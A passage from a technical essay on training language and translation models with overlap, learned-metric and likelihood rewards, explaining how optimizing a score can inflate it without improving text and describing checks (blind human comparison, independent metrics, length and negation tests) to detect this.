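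Another approach is to show the reference to a language model that judges answers. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models reference answers written by GPT-4o and told them how to use these when choosing between two answers. The models agreed with people 79.1% of the time on average, compared with 73.7% for a similar prompt without a reference. Models that then trained on their own judgments improved more when they judged with references, and did about as well as with a specially trained reward model. This was also more effective than training on BLEU or BERTScore.

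A third family of rewards uses the model's own probabilities. The model writes out its reasoning, and a program then replaces its answer with the reference and calculates the probability the model assigns to that text. Reasoning that makes the reference more probable gets a higher reward. This needs no string matching, but a synonym can still lower the reward sharply. Suppose the model assigns the four tokens of a reference probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 and 0.9, because a different word was more probable in third place. The geometric mean is 0.29, while the ordinary average is 0.68. *RLPR* (2025) uses the ordinary average because a single improbable token lowers it less. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such rewards, reports that this average separated right from wrong answers much better than a rule-based checker did, but that probability rewards still give correct paraphrases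 too little credit.

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, found that using the probability of the whole reference as the reward worked well for short maths answers but taught the models little or nothing on long proofs. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a 200-token answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. Their method subtracts a group baseline without dividing by the standard deviation, so rewards that small hardly change the model. Using the logarithm of the probability avoids this problem, but it only matched ordinary imitation, and the models almost stopped reasoning. On proofs, Llama's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9. Kwiatkowski and colleagues judged long answers by the probability the models gave the references, so their results don't show whether the models' own answers improved.

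In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, the average-probability reward from *RLPR* scored 36.7 on Qwen2.5-7B, 5 points above BLEU and about level with imitation.

### Why BLEU did not ruin the answers

Earlier systems improved little when trained with overlap rewards. Google's raters saw no improvement in 2016, and some summarizers learned to write fragments. Several conditions had changed by 2025, and the experiments isolate the effects of some changes better than others.

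The starting model explains much of the success. A base model that answers a request for headlines with a programming exercise can improve greatly just by staying on topic, and n-gram overlap is good enough to detect that. This is consistent with the results: base models improved, most models already trained for chat got worse, and prompts with low initial scores worked better. The gains also depended on the information in the reward, since random rewards barely helped Qwen2.5-7B and harmed the smaller model. The difference between the 7B and 3B models suggests that the model also needs some existing ability.

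There is weaker evidence that the reward worked because strong models wrote the references. References by a mediocre model worked nearly as well as Claude's, while those by Gemini, one of the strongest models, failed. Among these models, a suitable reference length mattered more than the ability of the model that wrote the references. Poor references may still do harm. Li and colleagues used Reddit answers, web documents and output from an older language model as references, and training the 3B model to imitate them lowered its rating from 3.59 to 2.59. The ROUGE-L reward lowered it only to 3.37, perhaps because the model kept choosing among its own answers.

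Short training could also have prevented damage. Chang and colleagues made one pass through 5,000 prompts and didn't test much longer training. The model that learned to repeat critiques did so only in the later stages of training, so one pass may have ended before BLEU's faults became apparent.

IFEval helps test the last possibility, that the answers improved mainly by an LLM judge's standards, because it uses programs to check whether an answer obeys instructions about things like wording and format. With the BLEU reward, Jiang and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score from 24.7 to 39.5, so its improvement was not just a matter of the judge's taste. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, rose from 34.3 to 39.6, but its IFEval score fell from 76.8 to 69.2.

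## How to check whether training improved the text or only the score

Training a model on a score will probably raise that score whether or not the text improves. Measures not used in training give better evidence, especially the judgments of people who compare the old and new output without knowing which is which.

### Why the trained score loses value as evidence

A translation's true quality is the average rating that a very large panel of careful readers would give it. Every automatic score differs from true quality by some error. If a system writes eight translations of a sentence and we pick the one with the highest score, we favour good translations, but also translations whose scores are too high.

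| Translation | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 62 | 70 | 66 | 74 | 58 | 68 | 72 | 66 |
| Error | +3 | −6 | +9 | −5 | +4 | −8 | −2 | +5 |
| Score | 65 | 64 | 75 | 69 | 62 | 60 | 70 | 71 |

The errors add up to zero, so the average score equals the average quality, 67. Picking C, which has the highest score, gives a score 8 points above the average but a quality of 66, which is 1 point below it.

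Picking by a noisy score still usually improves quality somewhat. Suppose quality and the score's error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 6 and 8 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(36 + 64) = 10, and their correlation with quality is 6/10 = 0.6. On average, 36% of a high score's lead over the mean comes from quality and 64% from error.

| Candidates | Winner's lead in score | Part that is quality | Part that is error |
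|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.2 | 5.1 | 9.1 |
| 64 | 23.4 | 8.4 | 15.0 |

The score rises almost three times as much as quality. Among the top-scoring outputs from each of many sets of 64, its correlation with quality also falls to only about 0.3, because their scores are all high and vary little.

Quality can even fall if a fault in the metric gives a few bad outputs high scores. Suppose one output in 100 is 30 points worse than average but scores 50 points above average. A set of eight contains such an output 8% of the time, and the average gain from picking the highest-scoring output shrinks from 5.1 to 2.4 points. A set of 64 contains one 47% of the time, and the output picked is on average 9.8 points worse than an ordinary one. Stiennon and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in quality when they picked summaries by ROUGE.

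Picking the best of several real translations can be harder than this example suggests. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, took eight systems' translations of each of about 200 English passages, for both Chinese and Russian. Reference-free learned metrics ranked the human raters' favourite first 11% to 18% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random pick. The best LLM judges, which compared the translations in pairs, reached 22% for Chinese and 37% for Russian. Noise in the human ratings limits all these figures, but it doesn't explain why the judges did so much better than the metrics.

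### Six checks and their cost

Before training, a developer should set aside some texts and save the starting model's output on them, to compare with the output of later versions.

| Check | Warning sign | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A measure of a different kind | It stalls or falls while the trained score rises | Seconds for an overlap score, minutes for a learned metric, a fee for many LLM judges |
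| Blind comparison by people | They have no preference, or prefer the old version | About 20 hours of rating |
| Length, repetition and variety | Any of them drifts steadily as the reward rises | Seconds |
| BLEU by n-gram length | Unigram precision rises while 4-gram precision falls | Nothing extra |
| Facts and negation | More statements are altered or reversed | A few hours to build the test, then minutes per run |
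| Repeated scoring during training | The trained score keeps rising after the others stop | Storage, and the automatic checks again each time |

The separate measure must have different faults from the reward. For a model trained on BLEU, it could be a learned metric or an LLM judge. For a model trained on a learned metric, an overlap score or a judge from another model family is a better choice than a second learned metric. For example, *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) used one reference-free metric only to select translations, then evaluated them with BLEU, chrF++, three other learned metrics and, for English–Japanese, human ratings.

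The measure used for the check also can't be used for smaller decisions, such as which saved version of the model to keep. If each version's BLEU varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions will score about 0.5 points above the average.

When the two scores disagree, reading a few dozen of the outputs they disagree on often shows why. A random sample may miss these outputs, because a minority of sentences can cause a large change in the total score.

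For the human comparison, raters see both versions of a text in random order, without labels, and may declare a tie. If they prefer the new version in 60% of the pairs where they have a preference, about 200 such pairs give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If half of all pairs are ties, raters need to see 400 pairs, or 800 texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that raters spent 23 to 101 seconds on a passage of about 100 words, depending on the language pair. At 90 seconds each, 800 texts of that length take 20 hours.

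Few teams can afford a human comparison for every version. A sensible compromise is to run the cheap checks often and the human comparison once or twice, including before release.

Raters also need to be asked directly about the qualities the developer cares about, such as consistent names and tone. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues assembled documents from several systems' output, and the usual ratings did not reflect the inconsistencies in them.

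An LLM judge can extend the comparison to more texts, but it should judge each pair in both orders. When Wu, Troshin and colleagues reversed the order, Gemini 3.5 Flash's verdict changed on 10% to 14% of pairs, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdict changed on about half.

Simple counts can reveal many of the faults that training on overlap has produced. These include the average length, the share of outputs that hit the length limit, and the share of n-grams that repeat within an output. Dividing the number of distinct n-grams across all outputs by the total number of n-grams measures variety, but comparisons should use equal amounts of text because longer texts repeat more. A list of the most common opening words would have shown how often the chat models that Chang and colleagues trained on BLEU began their responses with "Certainly!"

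The four n-gram precisions can change while BLEU stays the same. In this invented example, the brevity penalty is 1 both times.

| | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.0% | 35.0% | 22.0% | 14.0% | 28.4 |
| After training | 66.0% | 37.0% | 21.0% | 12.6% | 28.4 |

If the new output contains more of the reference's words but fewer of its longer phrases, the model may be collecting likely words without putting them into good sentences, or only ordering its phrases differently. Someone has to read the output to tell which. If the n-gram precisions barely change and the brevity penalty accounts for the gain, the model has mostly learned to write longer output.

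Errors in facts and negation need a separate test because they are rare and hardly affect an average score. A program can check whether numbers and dates are preserved, and an LLM judge can check whether any statement has switched between affirmed and denied, as in the negation test described earlier. The test needs a large sample because even if none of 300 outputs reverses a negation, the true rate could be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.

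The last check is for deciding when to stop training. The developer saves a version of the model every few hundred updates and plots all the measures together. One flat reading may be noise, but if the score used for training rises over two or three readings while the other measures stall or fall, the developer should stop and go back to the last version before they diverged. Because the other measures helped to choose that version, the final comparison needs texts that were not used in these checks.

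### When the reward is a learned metric

BLEU gives no credit for synonyms and drops only slightly when a translation omits "not". In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) tested whether BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, would be a safer reward. For each source sentence, they took ten candidate translations from beam search and trained the model to make the highest-reward candidate more probable relative to the lowest-reward one. They also trained models the same way with smoothed BLEU as the reward.

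| Translation into English from | BLEU before | BLEU after BLEU reward | BLEU after BLEURT reward | BLEURT before | BLEURT after BLEURT reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 | 30.98 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.11 | 34.47 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.20 | 35.11 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.81 | 28.92 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.202 |

The Japanese system's BLEU score collapsed after training with BLEURT as the reward, but crowd workers saw no such collapse in translation quality. They compared translations from German, Russian and Japanese with the reference, using 50 sentences per language and three workers per sentence. Across all three languages, the BLEURT-trained models covered more of the meaning than the starting models in 23% of cases and less in 17%. They were more fluent in 21% and less fluent in another 21%. For Japanese alone, they covered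 more of the meaning in 26% and less in 29%.

The gain in coverage amounts to about 35 sentences against 25, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four. Compared with the starting models, the BLEU-trained models did at least as well, with better adequacy in 26% of cases and worse in 16%. The study is therefore weak evidence that BLEURT is the better reward, but stronger evidence that BLEU scores can fall a lot without readers noticing much harm.

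Shu and colleagues also read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply and BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 to be better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. In many of the better ones, the model had replaced a word with one closer in meaning to the reference. But they found that BLEURT could change a lot when only a rare surname changed, and longer training might exploit this kind of error.

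The earlier example with 64 candidates shows how BLEU can fall while quality rises. The winner's quality is 8.4 points above average, and the score used to pick it adds an error of 15.0. If a second score has errors of the same typical size, its result depends on how those errors correlate with the first score's errors.

| Correlation between the two scores' errors | Winner's lead by the second score |
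|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.9 |
| 0 | 8.4 |
| −0.7 | −2.1 |

If a second metric's errors are unrelated to those of the metric used in training, its score shows the true gain on average. If the errors are similar, the second score also exaggerates the gain. The errors could plausibly be negatively correlated when a learned metric overrates free wording and BLEU underrates it. In that case, BLEU can fall even though the text is better.

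### Picking by one metric and grading with its relative

Some translation systems also use learned metrics to choose their output, in a method called *minimum Bayes risk decoding*. The system generates many translations of a sentence, scores each one using the others as references, and outputs the one with the highest average score. With 128 candidates, this takes more than 16,000 comparisons per sentence. A faster version scores each candidate once with a reference-free metric.

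In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term *metric interference* for evaluating a system with a metric that influenced its output, or with a related metric. They used a 7-billion-parameter translation model to generate 20 candidate translations of each sentence in WMT's 2023 English-to-Chinese test. The first row below is for the model's ordinary output, made by taking the most probable token at each step.

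| Translation picked by | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 | BLEURT | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own probabilities | 44.46 | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 |
| COMET-22 | 40.21 | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 |
| BLEURT | 39.14 | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 |
| BLEU | 44.34 | 42.99 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 |

Choosing translations by their COMET-22 score also raises their score on the related metric COMETKiwi, while both overlap scores fall by more than 3 points. A developer who used COMETKiwi as an independent check would conclude that the translations had improved, while one who used BLEU would conclude that they had got worse, and the table can't show which is right. Metrics also disagreed in a Chinese–English test that used an LLM judge. Choosing translations by their Prometheus 2 rating raised that rating from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78.

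In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) used metrics to pick from 128 translations by Gemini 1.0 Pro and had human raters mark errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs. Picking by a single learned metric generally gave translations no better than ordinary output, and some sets were significantly worse. Other learned metrics had scored several of these worse sets significantly higher than ordinary output.

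Asked whether an order has shipped, a seller replies in Chinese that it hasn't yet but can go out in the afternoon. The ordinary translation was correct, but selecting with either MetricX or XCOMET, a relative of COMET, gave a readable but wrong version containing the words "don't have it in stock yet". Kovacs and colleagues suggest that this method can favour an invented detail if many candidates share it, because a metric like MetricX compares candidates with one another and not with the original.

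Earlier studies found that people preferred translations picked this way. Kovacs and colleagues think the method used to help by making translations more fluent, and that it has little left to improve now that ordinary output is already fluent. If so, a reward that helped an older model may not help a newer one, and its faults may be all that shows.

Interference is weaker when a metric is used only to select the training data. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 examples selected from 10 million using COMETKiwi. Its BLEU for English–Chinese was 26.16, compared with 21.70 for a model trained on random examples, and its scores on the other metrics were better too. However, the best score on each metric still went to the model trained on data selected using that metric or a closely related one, so these scores don't show which selection was best.

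### What happened in public rankings

At WMT in 2024, Tower-v2, a system that picked its translations with COMET, came first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human ratings. The next year, the organisers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among candidates. They had combined learned metrics with LLM judges to reduce this bias, but learned metrics tend to agree with one another, and some participants had used the same kind of LLM judge as a reward.

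The human ratings supported the warning. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system trained with GRPO on rewards from XCOMET and an LLM judge, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. For English–Japanese, raters gave it 79.9 out of 100, compared with 85.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tied it for roughly eighth place. For Egyptian Arabic, they gave it 3.2, compared with 77.0 for GPT-4.1. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues note that systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, an error that reference-free metrics would probably miss.

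The organisers say only that the rewards may explain the gap. The training may well have helped, since Shy-hunyuan-MT has just 7 billion parameters and raters placed it second or joint second in several language pairs. Nobody rated the model before its reward training, so although the results show that the automatic ranking overrated it, they don't show that the training made it worse.

Using BLEU or chrF alone would not have fixed the ranking. Pombal and colleagues tested how well metrics agreed with human judgments when comparing Tower-v2 with the other 2024 systems, using WMT's system-level measure. COMET, which had been used to pick Tower-v2's translations, scored 0.83, and chrF scored 0.60. When Tower-v2 was compared with only its strongest competitors, COMET scored 0.68 and chrF 0.46. A fall in overlap is therefore a good reason to look at the output, but overlap scores are a poor way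 to decide which system is better.

They also tried to correct the inflated score by training a model to predict COMET from several other metrics, using translations that COMET had not influenced. They then used the prediction in place of the suspect system's COMET score. In the main test, this raised agreement only from 0.678 to 0.685 against the strongest competitors and made no difference over all systems. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems reached 0.87 overall, but it was the best of many variants.

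### Mixed rewards and overlap as a guard

Combining scores helps if their errors differ. Suppose two scores like the one in the first example each have a correlation of 0.6 with quality. If their errors are independent, their average has a correlation of 0.73, and using it to pick the best of 64 gains 10.2 points of quality, compared with 8.4 for one score alone. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the gain is only 8.7. Adding an overlap score to a learned metric can therefore help more than adding a second learned metric, provided the overlap score is accurate enough.

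Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates by each of several metrics and picked the one with the best average rank. The mix that did best with raters combined learned metrics with BLEU, chrF and other overlap scores, and was significantly better than ordinary output. It isn't clear how much the overlap scores contributed. In the German and Chinese results by type of text, the same mix without overlap scores had fewer errors in five of the seven categories. Combining metrics doesn't always help in training either. In Chang and colleagues' experiment with chat models, BLEU combined with a reward model did slightly worse than BLEU alone.

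A weighted sum also allows a gain in one score to offset a loss in another. If the reward is BLEURT plus a small multiple of BLEU, a large enough rise in BLEURT will outweigh any loss of overlap. A developer who wants overlap only as a guard can set a floor instead, for example by stopping training when chrF on the development texts falls more than 2 points below its starting value. GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from an earlier model is different because it discourages any large change, including one towards the references.

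A minimum overlap score is most useful against faults that learned metrics tend to miss, such as the wrong language, untranslated text or a fluent but irrelevant ending. It won't catch a wrong date or a missing "not", because these errors barely change the overlap. It can also stop useful training. Allowing a drop of only one BLEU point would have rejected the German model that Shu and colleagues trained on BLEURT, although raters found its coverage better than the starting model's in 23% of cases and worse in 12%. It is therefore safest to pause training when the score falls below the minimum and have people compare the two versions. If the developer also adds chrF to the reward, chrF is no longer an independent check and another measure has to replace it.
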